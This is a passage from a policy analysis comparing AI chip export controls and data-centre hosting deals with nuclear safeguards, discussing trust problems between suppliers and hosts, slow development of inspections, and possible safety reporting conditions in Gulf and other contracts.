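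Belfield argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use nuclear items that suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Both sides seem right about different things. A few governments can withhold the newest chips, but the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so withholding chips mostly delays other countries. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can cause such a delay.

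Both sides would also have to trust each other. O'Keefe worries that a country might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. A host has the opposite worry, that it might admit inspectors and then lose its access anyway, as customers did in June 2026. Measures that protect one side tend to expose the other. The supplier can safely share online access because it can switch that access off, but this also makes it a poor reward for the host. Belfield mentions chips that would stop working unless another party regularly renewed their permission. These would solve the supplier's problem, but they would let a foreign party shut down chips in the host's own data centre.

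Nuclear inspections also developed slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, began work in 1957, but its members agreed on the model for today's inspections only in the early 1970s. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites researchers who think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what stability means. A few countries that host data centres could agree on inspections sooner, but with no chips to withhold, they could bargain only with their sites.

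### Do any deals contain a safety condition?

The security conditions in the Emirati, Saudi and Qatari chip deals address one part of safety by reducing theft and smuggling. None of the announced terms appears to require anyone to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities, report an accident or let the host inspect how customers use the chips, though most of the contracts are secret and may contain such a condition. Egan's advice on the Gulf deals also emphasises security. She asks for safeguards so that the two countries do not overtake the United States in compute.

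Among access deals, Abu Dhabi's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to a safety commitment, because it leaves the final decision on each permit to an official. This limits the damage the model's mistakes can do in one office, but it governs only the model's use, not the model itself. The strongest safety promises of 2026 were those Anthropic made to the US government to end the June cut-off.

A host could base a modest safety condition on existing rules. Brazil's courts must report serious problems with generative AI within 72 hours, and Japan's purchasing guideline requires a new check after a major model update. A hosting contract could give the operator the same 72 hours to report break-ins, missing chips and dangerous behaviour by AI agents running on the site, and a contract for model access could require the same check after updates. If the operator failed to report, the host could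 refuse to expand the site's power supply until an outside inspector had visited. The operator might accept this more readily than a fine, because it could avoid the delay by reporting on time.
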